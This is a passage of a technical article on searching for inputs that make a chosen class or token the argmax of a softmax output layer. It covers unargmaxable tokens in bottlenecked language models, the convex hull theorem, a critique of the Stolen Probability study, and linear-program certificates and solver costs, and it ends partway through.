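# Finding an input that a classifier assigns to a chosen class: exact and heuristic search

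## What the search looks for: the decision region of one class

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or the start of a sentence, computes a score for each class on a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest score. Language models are classifiers too. Each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary is a class, and the model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token. The reverse of predicting a class from an input is to choose a class and search for an input on which it has the highest score, or for a proof that no such input exists.

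A developer auditing a model may want to know whether it can produce every output on its list, and ordinary testing is bad at revealing this. Grivas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Unargmaxable Outputs in Bottlenecked Neural Networks*, points out that training is unlikely to make a common output impossible, and that standard metrics hardly change when a rare one is missing. But an output that was rare in training may become common in use, and if the missing outputs concern a minority group, the model is unfair to that group and average scores will not show it.

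The other main use is robustness testing, where an engineer checks whether a small change to a correctly classified image makes a wrong class win. An input that makes the chosen class win is a failure in this test but a good result for the auditor.

### From input to prediction

It helps to cut the network in two. Everything before the last layer is the encoder, which turns the raw input into a feature vector: a list of d numbers, written x. The last layer is the output layer. For each class i it holds a weight vector w_i, also d numbers long, and usually one extra number b_i, the bias. The score of class i is

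w_i·x + b_i

where the dot means "multiply the matching entries and add up". This score is the logit of the class. With the weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W and the biases in a list b, all the logits together are Wx + b.

Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Because the exponential function is increasing and every class has the same denominator, softmax never changes the order of the classes. The class with the highest logit, called the argmax, is therefore also the most probable, and comparing logits is enough to find it.

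This makes the contest between two classes linear. Let t be the chosen class and i any rival. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, derive the condition for t to beat i, which comes down to three lines:

```
P(i | x) < P(t | x)
⇔  w_i·x + b_i < w_t·x + b_t
⇔  (w_i − w_t)·x + (b_i − b_t) < 0
```

The second line follows from cancelling the shared denominator and taking logarithms, and the last line moves all terms to the left side. Because the weights and biases are fixed, the result is a linear inequality in x. The points where its left side equals zero form a hyperplane (a line when d = 2, a plane when d = 3), and the inequality restricts x to one side of it, a half-space.

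Class t is the argmax at x if it scores higher than each of the other n − 1 classes there. Each comparison restricts x to a half-space, so the feature vectors that satisfy all of them form an intersection of n − 1 half-spaces, called the decision region of class t. This region is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it, and it can be empty. The decision region among raw inputs is the set of images or texts that the encoder maps into this intersection. That set has no such simple shape, because the encoder is not linear.

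Grivas and colleagues call a class argmaxable if some feature vector makes it the *sole* argmax, and unargmaxable if none does, so that its region in feature space is empty. If ties counted, every class in an output layer without biases would be argmaxable, because x = 0 gives them all a logit of zero.

### A classifier with five classes

The table describes an output layer with two features, no biases and five classes. For each class, it gives the weight vector, the logit in general and at the point x = (1, 3), and the angle that the class's decision region spans around the origin.

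| Class | Weight vector | Logit | Logit at (1, 3) | Width of region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | 3x1 | 3 | 144.2° |
| 2 | (0, 1) | x2 | 3 | 74.7° |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | −x1 − x2 | −4 | 130.6° |
| 4 | (1, 0.8) | x1 + 0.8x2 | 3.4 | 10.5° |
| 5 | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.3x1 + 0.2x2 | 0.9 | none |

An angle is the right measure because the classifier has no bias terms. Doubling x doubles every logit without changing their order, so only the direction of x matters and every region is a cone with its tip at the origin.

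Class 4 beats class 1 when x1 + 0.8x2 > 3x1, which simplifies to x2 > 2.5x1. It beats class 2 when x1 + 0.8x2 > x2, or x2 < 5x1. Both conditions can hold only if x1 is positive, and class 4 then also beats classes 3 and 5. So class 4 wins exactly where x1 > 0 and 2.5 < x2/x1 < 5, a cone about 10.5 degrees wide. At the point (1, 3), inside this cone, softmax gives class 4 a probability of 41% and classes 1 and 2 28% each, so a class can win with a probability below 50%.

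Class 5 never has the largest logit, in any direction. The proof, given later, uses a theorem about convex hulls. Trial and error can't establish this, because even after a million failed attempts the next one might succeed. It can establish that class 4 has the largest logit somewhere, since a single such point is enough and anyone can check it by computing five logits.

### Why language models have a bottleneck

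No input is assigned to class 5 because the layer has too few features. It computes five logits from two numbers, so the logit vectors it can produce form a plane in five-dimensional space. This plane crosses the region where the fourth logit is largest but misses the region where the fifth is. The layer can produce only 20 of the 120 possible rankings of the five classes.

An output layer with fewer features than classes is a bottleneck, and language models have severe ones. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) described typical models of the time as having a few hundred features for a vocabulary of up to about 100,000 tokens. Models have since gained features, but they still have far fewer features than tokens. Among the models that Grivas lists from around 2024, LLaMa 2 has 4,096 features for 32,000 tokens and Command-R has 8,192 for 256,000. *Copy-Paste Language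 Models* (2026) still describes the mismatch as common. It persists mostly because removing it would take too many weights. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and as many features, the output layer alone would have ten billion.

Yang and colleagues studied how much this restricts a model by looking at whole probability distributions. They imagined a table with one row per context, one column per token, and the logarithm of the true probability in each cell. The rank of this table is roughly the number of independent patterns in its rows. If the rank exceeds d + 1, no encoder, however powerful, can get the probabilities right in every context. They hypothesized, but did not prove, that the table for natural language has a very high rank.

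Making one token win requires much less than matching a whole distribution. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, show that two features are enough to let every token win, however large the vocabulary. If the weight vectors are different points on a circle of radius 1, setting x equal to w_t makes token t win, because the logit of t is 1 and the logit of any other token is the cosine of the angle between its weight vector and w_t, which is less than 1. Lengthening x brings the probability of t arbitrarily close to 1.

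More demanding targets need more features, but not a huge number. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) proves that a layer can approach every even split among k tokens if and only if it has at least 2k features. For k = 1, where there is a single clear winner, this again gives two features. Basri and Jacobs (2026) find in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of top tokens.

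So a bottleneck can leave some tokens with empty regions, but it doesn't have to. These results mostly concern what some choice of weights can do. In a trained model, whether a particular token has a region depends on the weights that training produced. The circle construction gives every token a region, but with 100,000 tokens the average region is only 0.0036 degrees wide.

### Existence, reach and search

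If a token never appears in a model's output, however people prompt it, the model may still be able to produce it. Concluding that it cannot treats three separate questions as one.

*Does a winning feature vector exist?* The answer depends only on W and b. For class 5 in the example it is no.

Grivas treats the existence of a winning feature vector separately from whether the encoder can produce it. He assumes an idealised encoder that can produce any list of d numbers. This is false of real networks, but the assumption is useful because it can only overestimate which classes can win. If no feature vector makes a class win, the class is "unargmaxable" for the whole network. An "argmaxable" class has a feature vector that makes it win at the output layer, but there may be no actual text that the encoder maps to such a vector.

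Biases make this gap easy to see. If class 5 has a bias of 1 and the other classes have a bias of zero, the logits at x = 0 are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so class 5 has the largest logit there and becomes argmaxable. But its region lies entirely within 1.6 of the origin, so an encoder whose feature vectors all had length 2 or more would never produce a vector in it. Grivas and colleagues warn of the opposite case, in which a region lies too far out for the range of values the encoder can produce.

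Training can also fall short of what a network could do in principle. Godey and Artzi built a toy language in which every sequence is a single repeated symbol. Their circle argument shows that two features are enough for this, and they gave their model 576. Learning still became harder as they raised the vocabulary from 1,024 symbols towards 131,072, until no learning rate they tried worked properly. They trained the encoder and output layer together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the difficulty, but it is a good reason not to infer that a model *will* produce a token from the fact that it could.

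Whether a search can find the vector within its budget depends on the search as much as on the model. Class 4 wins in about 3% of all directions, so a search that tries ten random directions will miss it roughly three times in four, and one that tries a hundred will miss it about one time in twenty. When a search misses, it returns nothing, exactly as it would for class 5.

Search difficulty may still tell us something about the encoder. Encoders are usually trained by gradient descent, which is also a step-by-step search. Grivas and colleagues conjecture that when a region is hard for a search algorithm to find, it is also hard to train an encoder to reach it. They left this for future work.

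### Complete and incomplete methods

A complete method always ends with either a winning input or a proof that none exists, while an incomplete method may end with neither. *E-Globe* (2026), a paper on verifying neural networks, makes the same distinction and adds that complete methods scale poorly to large networks. A complete method is practical for the output layer alone, because a linear program (the maximisation of a linear quantity under linear inequalities) can decide whether an intersection of half-spaces is empty. The linear program can be slow with tens of thousands of classes, so Grivas and colleagues first run a quick incomplete search that reflects x from one side of a hyperplane to the other.

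A time limit can make a complete method incomplete in practice. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a verifier that is complete in theory to whole networks, where the problem is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case quickly). The experiments cap each query at 45 seconds of search and record "unknown" when time runs out. In the main results, time ran out in about 1% of cases on a set of handwritten digits and 5% on TaxiNet, another test network.

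A method can miss an input that exists, or it can declare a reachable class unreachable. The quick search of Grivas and colleagues can only make the first error. When it succeeds, it has found an input x that the classifier assigns to the chosen token. When it fails, it labels the token "potentially unargmaxable" and passes it to the exact method. If a failed search is taken as proof that no such input exists, an auditor can raise a false alarm about a harmless token, and a robustness tester can declare a vulnerable network safe, which is usually the more serious mistake.

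Declaring a reachable class unreachable is worse than giving up, because the declaration is false. Verification researchers call a method sound if every property it declares true is true, and they now test for this directly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark called SoundnessBench, in which every problem has a counterexample, some of them planted where standard search methods have trouble finding them. A search that finds no counterexample has missed one, but a verifier that reports that none exists has made a false claim and probably contains a bug.

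A correct proof about an idealised network may not hold for the deployed one. Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers in ways that depend on the hardware and software. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses this difference to build networks that mislead every sound verifier its authors know of. The proof holds for the idealised network, but the deployed copy can still change its output to another class.

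## Small language models: ruling out directions one by one

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, looked for words with empty decision regions in small language models that they had trained. Their motivating example was "the United States of America". After the first four words, "America" is almost certain to come next, but it is a relatively infrequent word, and infrequent words often end up with short weight vectors. Longer vectors can surround a short one on every side. Demeter and colleagues argued that the word with the short vector then loses probability to the surrounding words in every context, even where no other word fits. They called this the stolen probability effect.

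### The convex hull theorem

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In two dimensions it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A point lies in the hull exactly when it is a weighted average of the points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1.

According to the theorem, if an output layer has no biases and a word's weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the other words' vectors, some other word always beats it. Demeter and colleagues prove this by contradiction, but there is a shorter way. Write the vector of word t as a weighted average of the others and take the dot product with any feature vector x:

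```
w_t   = λ_1 w_1 + ... + λ_m w_m      (λ_j ≥ 0, sum of λ_j = 1)
w_t·x = λ_1 (w_1·x) + ... + λ_m (w_m·x)
```

So the logit of t is a weighted average of other words' logits, with the same weights at every x. An average can't exceed its largest term, so at every x at least one other word scores at least as high as t. If w_t is in the interior of the hull, some other word scores strictly higher than t at every x except x = 0.

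This settles class 5 of the five-class example. Its weight vector is

w_5 = 0.2·w_1 + 0.5·w_2 + 0.3·w_3 = (0.6 − 0.3, 0.5 − 0.3) = (0.3, 0.2)

and its logit is therefore always 0.2 times that of class 1, plus 0.5 times that of class 2, plus 0.3 times that of class 3. At the point (1, 3) this gives 0.6 + 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.9, as in the table. The three weights are a certificate: anyone can check them with a few multiplications, and no further search for a winning input is needed.

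The converse also holds. If w_t lies outside the hull of the other vectors, some hyperplane separates it from them, and a feature vector perpendicular to that hyperplane, pointing towards w_t, makes t win. Grivas states the criterion in both directions. So without biases, a word has a region exactly when its vector lies outside the hull of the others. A bias changes the criterion, as in the earlier example where a bias of 1 gave class 5 a region.

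A point can also lie on the edge of the hull without being a corner. Suppose the example had a sixth class with weight vector (2, 0.4), halfway between classes 1 and 4. At x = (1, 2.5) the logits of classes 1, 4 and 6 are all exactly 3, so class 6 ties for first place. Wherever classes 1 and 4 have different logits, the higher of the two beats class 6. Class 6 can tie but never win alone, so it is unargmaxable. Demeter and colleagues cover this case by counting the words that tie. Tied words share the probability equally, so if there are three, none can get more than a third.

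The theorem also limits an interior word's probability to at most 50%, because for every x some other word is at least as probable. A word just inside a corner can come near 50%, while class 5 peaks at about 21%, near x = (−0.26, 0.15). Lengthening x makes the probability of a strictly interior word fall towards zero. For a corner word, lengthening x in a suitable direction brings the probability arbitrarily close to 100%.

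### Averaging several softmaxes

Half of the models that Demeter and colleagues tested use a mixture of softmaxes instead of an ordinary softmax layer. Yang and colleagues proposed this design to get around the rank limit. In these models, the encoder produces K feature vectors instead of one, the output layer turns each into a probability distribution, and the model predicts from a weighted average of the K distributions.

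It isn't obvious that the theorem still holds for a mixture, because a word can have the highest average probability without being the most probable word in any component. If three words get 50%, 40% and 10% in one component and 10%, 40% and 50% in the other, an even mixture gives them 30%, 40% and 30%, which makes the second word the most probable.

But an interior word can't win this way. The exponential function is convex, so e raised to an average of logits is at most the same average of the exponentials. Dividing by the denominator of component k gives

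P_k(t) ≤ λ_1 P_k(1) + ... + λ_m P_k(m)

*Fast and Simple Mixture of Softmaxes with BPE and Hybrid-LightRNN* (2018) notes that all the components share one matrix of word vectors. The weights λ are therefore the same in each component, and the inequality still holds after averaging over the components, so some other word is still at least as probable as t in the final distribution. In the three-word example, the middle word can't have been halfway between the other two, because its probability is 40% and the inequality would allow at most 30%.

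So without biases, the theorem and the 50% limit also hold for mixtures. Demeter and colleagues speculate that mixtures predict better partly because they reduce the stolen probability effect. With the weights fixed, an average of several distributions can't give a word more probability than the highest it gets from any one of them. So if they are right, the improvement must come from training, which may arrange the word vectors differently or make better use of them.

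### A substitute for the hull

The obvious next step was to compute the hull of a trained model's word vectors and list the words inside it. The standard algorithm, Quickhull, was too slow to use above about ten dimensions, and the models' word vectors had 50 to 200. Quickhull is slow because it constructs the whole surface of the hull, and the number of flat faces can grow very quickly with the dimension.

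Demeter and colleagues turned to a test for one word at a time. Word t is a corner if there is some direction x for which

x·(w_i − w_t) < 0 for every other word i

They judged it infeasible to search directly for a direction in which word t wins, although a linear program can find one. Instead they ruled out directions in which t loses. Moving x along the difference vector w_i − w_t raises word i's score relative to word t's, and so does moving it in any direction less than 90 degrees from that vector. Each rival word i therefore eliminates a range of directions, and if the rivals together eliminate all of them, t can't win.

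The number of directions in 200 dimensions is far too large to list, so the method works on coordinate planes:

1. Divide each plane into 256 arcs, each 2π/256 wide, or about 1.4 degrees.
2. For each rival i, find the arc that contains the angle φ of the difference vector in that plane.
3. Strike out every direction between φ − ω and φ + ω, where ω is a chosen angle below 90 degrees.
4. Call the word interior if no directions are left, and non-interior otherwise.

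This is sound in two dimensions but not in more, because the angle in one plane ignores all the other coordinates. For example, suppose six words in three dimensions have weight vectors of length 1 pointing both ways along each axis, and a seventh word is at (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). At x = (1, 1, 1), the seventh word has the highest logit, 1.2 against at most 1 for the others. But its projection onto any coordinate plane is (0.4, 0.4), inside the square that the other words form, and ruling out every direction within 80 degrees of the difference vectors leaves none in any plane. The paper doesn't specify how it combines the planes, but even the strictest rule, which requires every plane to be empty, would misclassify this word as interior.

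### Six models and their interior words

Demeter and colleagues trained AWD-LSTM (a recurrent language model) and the mixture of softmaxes on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, with 50, 100 and 200 features. They recorded the highest probability that each word reached anywhere in the training text, and averaged it over the 500 words with the highest values in each group. The random group was as large as the interior one. They also compared these models with a trigram model, which predicts each word from counts of three-word sequences and has no weight vectors.

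| Model | d | ω | Words called interior | Interior | Random | Non-interior | Trigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 50 | 70.3° | 6,155 | 0.004% | 8.1% | 44.3% | 20.7% |
| AWD-LSTM | 100 | 77.3° | 5,205 | 0.018% | 31.3% | 89.2% | 15.6% |
| AWD-LSTM | 200 | 81.6° | 2,064 | 0.113% | 43.3% | 99.0% | 12.5% |
| Mixture | 50 | 74.5° | 4,631 | 0.4% | 22.9% | 76.5% | 16.8% |
| Mixture | 100 | 80.2° | 4,371 | 8.6% | 50.5% | 92.9% | 22.6% |
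| Mixture | 200 | 83.0° | 2,009 | 40.0% | 51.4% | 97.3% | 30.9% |

In the smallest AWD-LSTM model, the interior words score 0.004% and the best 500 words score 44.3%. The random group is a fairer comparison, since the best 500 of a larger group will tend to score higher, but its 8.1% is still about two thousand times the interior figure. The trigram column makes the text a less likely explanation for the gap, because simple counts predicted many of the interior words with some confidence. In the largest mixture model, however, the interior words scored higher than they did under the trigram model.

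Demeter and colleagues blended trigram probabilities into the 100-feature mixture only in contexts likely to precede an interior word. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, fell from 645.6 to 306.7 on the interior words of the test set but barely changed over the whole test set, going from 67.4 to 67.0.

### How far the evidence goes

The counts of interior words are much weaker evidence than they look, because Demeter and colleagues set ω for each model to the lowest value that labelled at least 1,000 words interior. Every model would therefore reach 1,000 whatever its geometry. The settings in the table are all whole numbers of arcs, so it seems that an ω 1.4 degrees smaller would have given the first model fewer than 1,000 interior words instead of 6,155. Because ω differs between models, the fall from 6,155 to 2,064 doesn't show that unreachable words become rarer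 as features are added.

The method did well in the one reported check against an exact hull, which used only the first ten dimensions of the 100-feature mixture. Its precision was close to 100%, so almost every word it called interior was interior, but its recall was 68%, so it missed about a third of the interior words. Deleting coordinates preserves weighted averages, so every word inside the full hull is also inside the ten-dimensional one, and many corners of the full hull may fall inside it as well. Interior words are therefore at least as common in the test as in the full model, and probably much more common. High precision is easier to achieve when most candidates are interior, so it may not carry over to 100 or 200 dimensions.

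There is also reason to expect few genuine cases in that range. Grivas and colleagues gave output layers for 10,000 classes random weights and found that they should no longer expect unargmaxable classes beyond about 30 features. This doesn't refute the counts, because trained weights are not random, and some rare words could well lie inside the hull because their vectors are short. But a claim that thousands of words are interior at d = 100 would need better proof.

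A word can have a low probability for every feature vector that the encoder produced on the training text and still win for some other vector, so low probabilities don't prove that a word can never win. Class 4 would be such a case if the encoder never produced a vector in its narrow cone. Rare words could also have low probabilities wherever their own vectors lie, because the model has few examples to learn from.

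Demeter and colleagues checked whether their method was only picking out short vectors. Among words with vectors of similar length in the 100-feature mixture, the average highest probability was 1.4% for interior words and 4.1% for the rest. Interior words still scored lower, but non-interior words with short vectors also had low probabilities. They also cite the gap between interior and random words as a sign that the detection works, but any method that tended to select rare words would produce that gap. They acknowledge that they can't make precise claims about the method's accuracy without an exact hull.

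The largest mixture model raises a more specific doubt. A word that has a probability above 50% in some context is the argmax there, so it can't be unargmaxable. The model's average of 40% over 500 words leaves room for many such cases, though it doesn't prove there were any.

All the models also had biases, which the theorem omits. Demeter and colleagues dismiss them as small, averaging −0.13 for interior words and 0.02 for the others in one model. They also argue, correctly, that a bias changes the limit only by a constant factor, but a factor above 1 can be enough to give a word the highest score.

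The serious risk with this method is therefore that it declares a reachable word unreachable. It also declares some unreachable words reachable, as the 68% recall shows, because a word may not win in a direction that escapes elimination. The method produces neither a winning feature vector, which would prove that a word is reachable, nor a set of averaging weights, which would support the claim that it is unreachable.

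The theorem has held up better than the counts. *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (Chang and McCallum, 2022) derives it, for positive logits, as a special case of a result about groups of words. If the vectors for "king" and "woman" have the same sum as those for "queen" and "man", the first two words can't both outscore the last two, even if each can get the highest score on its own. This limit comes from how the vectors are arranged, so it holds for any number of features.

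Grivas wrote in 2024 that the literature contained no concrete examples of unreachable words before his own work, because precise tools were lacking. Exact checks have since found such words to be uncommon. One scan of 150 larger public models found them in 13. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) tested the idea that looking up similar contexts in stored text helps a language model by making unreachable words reachable. An exact check of two such models found no unreachable words in either, so the lookup could not have helped them in this way.

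## An exact answer for one class: the linear program

Demeter and colleagues eliminated losing directions because they thought searching directly for a winning one was infeasible. Grivas and colleagues searched directly with a linear program. For a chosen class, the program either finds a feature vector that makes the class win or shows that none exists within a stated range. It also accounts for the biases.

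### The program line by line

For a chosen class t, the program is:

```
maximise     r
subject to   (w_i − w_t)·x + r‖w_i − w_t‖ ≤ b_t − b_i    for every class i other than t
             −100 ≤ x_j ≤ 100                            for every feature j
             r ≥ ε
```

The unknowns are the d entries of x and an extra number r. The double bars mean the length of a vector, and ε is a small positive tolerance, such as 10⁻⁸.

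The first constraint includes a term in r because class t must score strictly higher than class i, and linear programs don't allow strict inequalities. Without that term, the constraint would only require t to score at least as high as i. In a layer without biases, all classes tie at x = 0, so x = 0 would then be a solution for every class, including class 5 of the five-class example.

The term in r removes this problem. The distance from x to the hyperplane where classes t and i tie is t's score minus i's score, divided by ‖w_i − w_t‖. The constraint therefore requires x to lie on t's side of that hyperplane and at least r away from it. Maximising r moves x as far as possible from the nearest boundary, to the decision region's Chebyshev centre, which is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the region. If r is positive, t scores higher than every other class, and if the best possible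 r is zero, t can at most tie for the highest score.

Grivas and colleagues write the last line as r > 0. This inequality is also strict, so in practice a solver needs a small tolerance instead of zero. If no x and r satisfy all the constraints, the solver reports that the program is infeasible, and Grivas and colleagues conclude that the class is unargmaxable.

The program can give a wrong answer if another class i has the same weight vector and bias as t. The two classes then tie everywhere, so neither can be the sole argmax. But because w_i − w_t is zero, the constraint for class i reduces to 0 ≤ 0, and the program may still return a positive r. Recomputing the logits at the returned x reveals the tie.

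### Solving it for class 4

In the five-class example there are no biases, and class 4 has four rivals:

```
class 1:     2x1 − 0.8x2 + 2.154r ≤ 0
class 2:     −x1 + 0.2x2 + 1.020r ≤ 0
class 3:    −2x1 − 1.8x2 + 2.691r ≤ 0
class 5:  −0.7x1 − 0.6x2 + 0.922r ≤ 0
```

Adding twice the second line to the first removes x1 and leaves 4.194r ≤ 0.4x2, or r ≤ 0.0954x2. Since x2 can't exceed 100, r can't exceed 9.54. The point x = (29.7, 100) reaches this limit and satisfies the other two constraints easily, so it is the solution.

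The logits there are 109.7 for class 4, 100 for class 2 and 89.2 for class 1. Softmax gives class 4 a probability of about 99.99%, compared with 41% at the point (1, 3).

The linear program does not depend on chance to find this narrow region, as random guessing does, and it can also find much narrower ones. In the circle construction with 100,000 tokens, the average region is 0.0036 degrees wide. A region of that width still gives an r of at least 0.003, far above a tolerance of 10⁻⁸.

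### Why the program needs a box

The second line of the program confines x to a box. Without it, the program for class 4 would have no solution, because r would have no maximum. If x and r satisfy the constraints of a layer without biases, so do 10x and 10r, and the solver could enlarge the ball forever. Grivas and colleagues add the box to prevent this, and also because the features in a real network are not arbitrarily large.

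However, r depends on the limits of the box. For class 4, r ≈ 0.954 with limits of ±10 instead of ±100, and r ≈ 95.4 with ±1,000. The class and its region are the same in all three cases. So without biases, r is not a property of the class alone, and comparing r between two models makes sense only if each box suits the range of that model's features.

Even within one box, r can rank classes differently from the width of their regions:

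| Class | Width of region | Centre found | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144.2° | (100, −6.8) | 95.4 |
| 2 | 74.7° | (−48.9, 100) | 67.6 |
| 3 | 130.6° | (−100, −100) | 121.3 |
| 4 | 10.5° | (29.7, 100) | 9.54 |
| 5 | none | (0, 0) | 0 |

Class 3 has a narrower region than class 1 but a larger r. Its region contains a corner of the box, and a corner is farther from the origin than the middle of a side. (The row for class 5 shows the result without the last constraint. With r ≥ ε, the program is infeasible.)

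The centre for class 4 lies on the edge of the box, so half of the ball lies outside it. This is allowed because the box constraint applies only to the centre x. Requiring the whole ball to fit in the box would give r ≈ 8.71 at (27.1, 91.3). The choice of constraint affects the size of r but not whether it can be positive.

Grivas and colleagues note that r also gives a lower bound on the volume of the region, since the region contains a ball of that radius. This bound is very weak in high dimensions. With 512 features, even the largest ball that fits in the box fills only about 10⁻⁵³⁴ of it. A long, thin region can have a small r and far more volume than the largest ball inside it, so a small r doesn't show that an encoder would rarely land in the region.

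### Proving that class 5 cannot win

For class 5 the useful answer is a proof. These are the leads of three of its rivals over it at a point x:

```
class 1:    2.7x1 − 0.2x2
class 2:   −0.3x1 + 0.8x2
class 3:   −1.3x1 − 1.2x2
```

Class 5 wins only if all of these are negative. If we multiply them by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and add the results, the x1 terms are 0.54 − 0.15 − 0.39 = 0 and the x2 terms are −0.04 + 0.40 − 0.36 = 0, so the weighted sum is zero at every x. Three negative numbers with positive weights can't add up to zero, so at every x some rival scores at least as high as class 5.

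These are the same weights that placed class 5 inside the convex hull of the other classes. Adding the program's constraints with these weights cancels x and leaves 1.499r ≤ 0, so r can't be positive.

An auditor doesn't have to guess such weights. Every linear program has a dual, which is the problem of finding the weighted combination of constraints that gives the tightest limit on the answer. Solvers usually work on both problems together and can return the weights, called multipliers. Here the multipliers prove that r can't exceed 9.54 for class 4 or zero for class 5.

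The same argument works with biases. At any x, the lead of class i over class t is

(w_i − w_t)·x + (b_i − b_t)

Suppose some weights λ_i, none negative and adding up to 1, average the other weight vectors to exactly w_t. The weighted average of the leads then no longer depends on x. It equals the weighted average of the rivals' biases minus b_t. If this is zero or more, the leads can't all be negative, and t can't win. The converse is a standard theorem about linear inequalities: if no x makes all the leads negative, weights of this kind exist. So when x can be any list of d numbers, class t is unargmaxable exactly when

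```
λ_1 w_1 + ... + λ_m w_m = w_t     and     λ_1 b_1 + ... + λ_m b_m ≥ b_t
```

for some such weights on the other classes.

Geometrically, each class i is a point at position w_i and height b_i. Class t has a region if and only if its point lies strictly above the upper surface of the other classes' convex hull, or outside the hull's footprint, where there is no surface.

The certificate can be short because, whenever suitable weights exist, there is a set with at most d + 1 positive weights. The proof for class 5 uses three, the maximum for two features. With 512 features and a vocabulary of 30,000, a proof needs at most 513 rivals, and checking it takes a few hundred thousand multiplications.

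### What a small bias can change

If class 5 has a bias of 0.1 and the other biases stay at zero, its weight vector still lies inside the hull, but each constraint now has 0.1 on the right. Adding the constraints with the same weights gives 1.499r ≤ 0.1, so the limit on r rises from zero to about 0.067.

The solution is near x = (−0.027, 0.044), where the logit is 0.101 for class 5, 0.044 for class 2, and lower for the rest. Class 5 has a probability of only about 22%, but this is the highest of any class, so class 5 is argmaxable.

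This class's region is bounded and lies within 0.16 of the origin. Farther out, the dot products outweigh the bias and another class scores higher. Unlike before, widening the box from ±100 to ±1,000 leaves r at 0.067, because the box no longer limits the ball.

A word whose weight vector is interior can still win if its bias exceeds the average bias of the words that surround it. Any excess, however small, creates a region where the word wins, and a larger excess creates a larger region. In the example, a bias of 1 makes the region ten times as wide as a bias of 0.1 does. Demeter and colleagues dismissed the biases in their models as small, and they were wrong to treat an interior weight vector as proof that a word can't win in a model with biases.

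A positive bias doesn't guarantee a region either. If we also give class 2 a bias of 0.3, the average bias of classes 1, 2 and 3, using the weights above, is 0.15. This is more than class 5's bias of 0.1, so class 5 becomes unargmaxable again. In the one model for which Demeter and colleagues gave averages, interior words had lower biases than the rest, so the biases probably made it harder for most of those words to win. But determining whether a particular word can win requires the layer's actual weights and biases, not averages.

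A negative bias can't eliminate a class whose weight vector lies outside the hull, but it can push the region where that class wins out of the box. Inside the box, class 4 leads both classes 1 and 2 by at most 13.3, at the point (33.3, 100). With a bias of −20, it loses everywhere in the box, and the program is infeasible. Class 4 still wins in a region that begins at (50, 150), so it is unargmaxable for features up to 100 but not for features without a limit.

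This case also has a certificate. One third of the logit of class 1 plus two thirds of the logit of class 2 is x1 + 0.667x2. Without its bias, class 4 scores x1 + 0.8x2, which is higher by 0.133x2, or at most 13.3 in the box. Its bias of −20 more than cancels this, so class 4 always scores below the weighted average. The averaged weight vector doesn't have to match w_4 exactly here, because the limit on x also limits how much the mismatch can raise class 4's score.

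Without biases, the box never changes the yes-or-no answer, because every region is a cone with its tip at the origin, and part of it lies in any box around the origin, however small. The tolerance can still matter, since a very narrow cone in a small box may have r below ε.

### What one answer costs

A program for one class has d + 1 unknowns and one constraint for each of the n − 1 rivals, plus the box. The constraints are dense, meaning nearly all their coefficients are nonzero. A translation model with 30,000 tokens and 1,024 features, about the size that Grivas and colleagues describe as typical, gives a program with 31 million coefficients. Command-R, with 256,000 tokens and 8,192 features, would give one with about 2.1 billion, which take up 17 gigabytes at the usual eight bytes each. Auditing the whole vocabulary means solving one such program for every token.

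Grivas and colleagues found the method slow above 1,000 classes and too slow to run on whole vocabularies. If each program took ten seconds, 30,000 tokens would take three and a half days. They used a quick search to handle most tokens first, then solved the remaining programs with Gurobi, a commercial solver. Their experiments on all 150 models took three days on a 12-core processor.

The constraints enclose a many-sided shape in the space of x and r, and the best r always occurs at one of its corners. The simplex method, one of the two classical ways of solving a linear program, moves from corner to corner, improving r as it goes. At the solution for class 4, three constraints hold exactly: those for classes 1 and 2, and x2 ≤ 100. This fits the general pattern of one exact constraint for each unknown.

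Interior-point methods move through the inside of the shape instead. They usually need only a few dozen steps, but each step requires solving a system of equations in all the unknowns. For the translation model, just setting up that system takes tens of billions of multiplications, compared with 31 million to compute all the logits at one point.

A common way to save work is to leave out most of the rival classes at first. For class 4, with class 1 as the only rival, the program returns (−100, 100), where class 2 wins. With class 2 added, it returns (29.7, 100), where class 4 beats every other class, so the constraints for classes 3 and 5 aren't needed. The shortcut is safe. A point where class t beats every other class is a valid answer even if the solver used only some of the constraints, and if no point lets class t beat the few rivals included, no point lets it beat all of them.

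Newer solvers are designed for graphics processors. They use first-order methods, which repeatedly multiply by the constraint matrix and its transpose instead of solving large systems of equations. PDLP is the best-known family. According to *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025), PDLP has performed well in tests, although researchers traditionally thought such methods could not reach high accuracy.

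*cuPDLPx*, a later version by Lu, Peng and Yang (2025), runs 7 to 12 times as fast as an earlier GPU solver, cuPDLP.jl, on two standard collections of problems. It also detected that all 334 programs in a test set had no solution or no finite maximum. This matters for auditing because an unargmaxable class produces an infeasible program.

These figures may not carry over to output layers, because part of cuPDLPx's speed comes from careful handling of sparse matrices, in which most entries are zero, and the constraints here are dense. But graphics processors multiply dense matrices very efficiently, and the programs for different tokens all use the same matrix W, so a purpose-built solver could probably process many tokens at once. Accuracy is a more serious concern than speed. A rough solution is enough for a class with r = 9.54, since anyone can check the logits, but not for a class whose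 region is a millionth of a unit across.

### How the cost grows in theory

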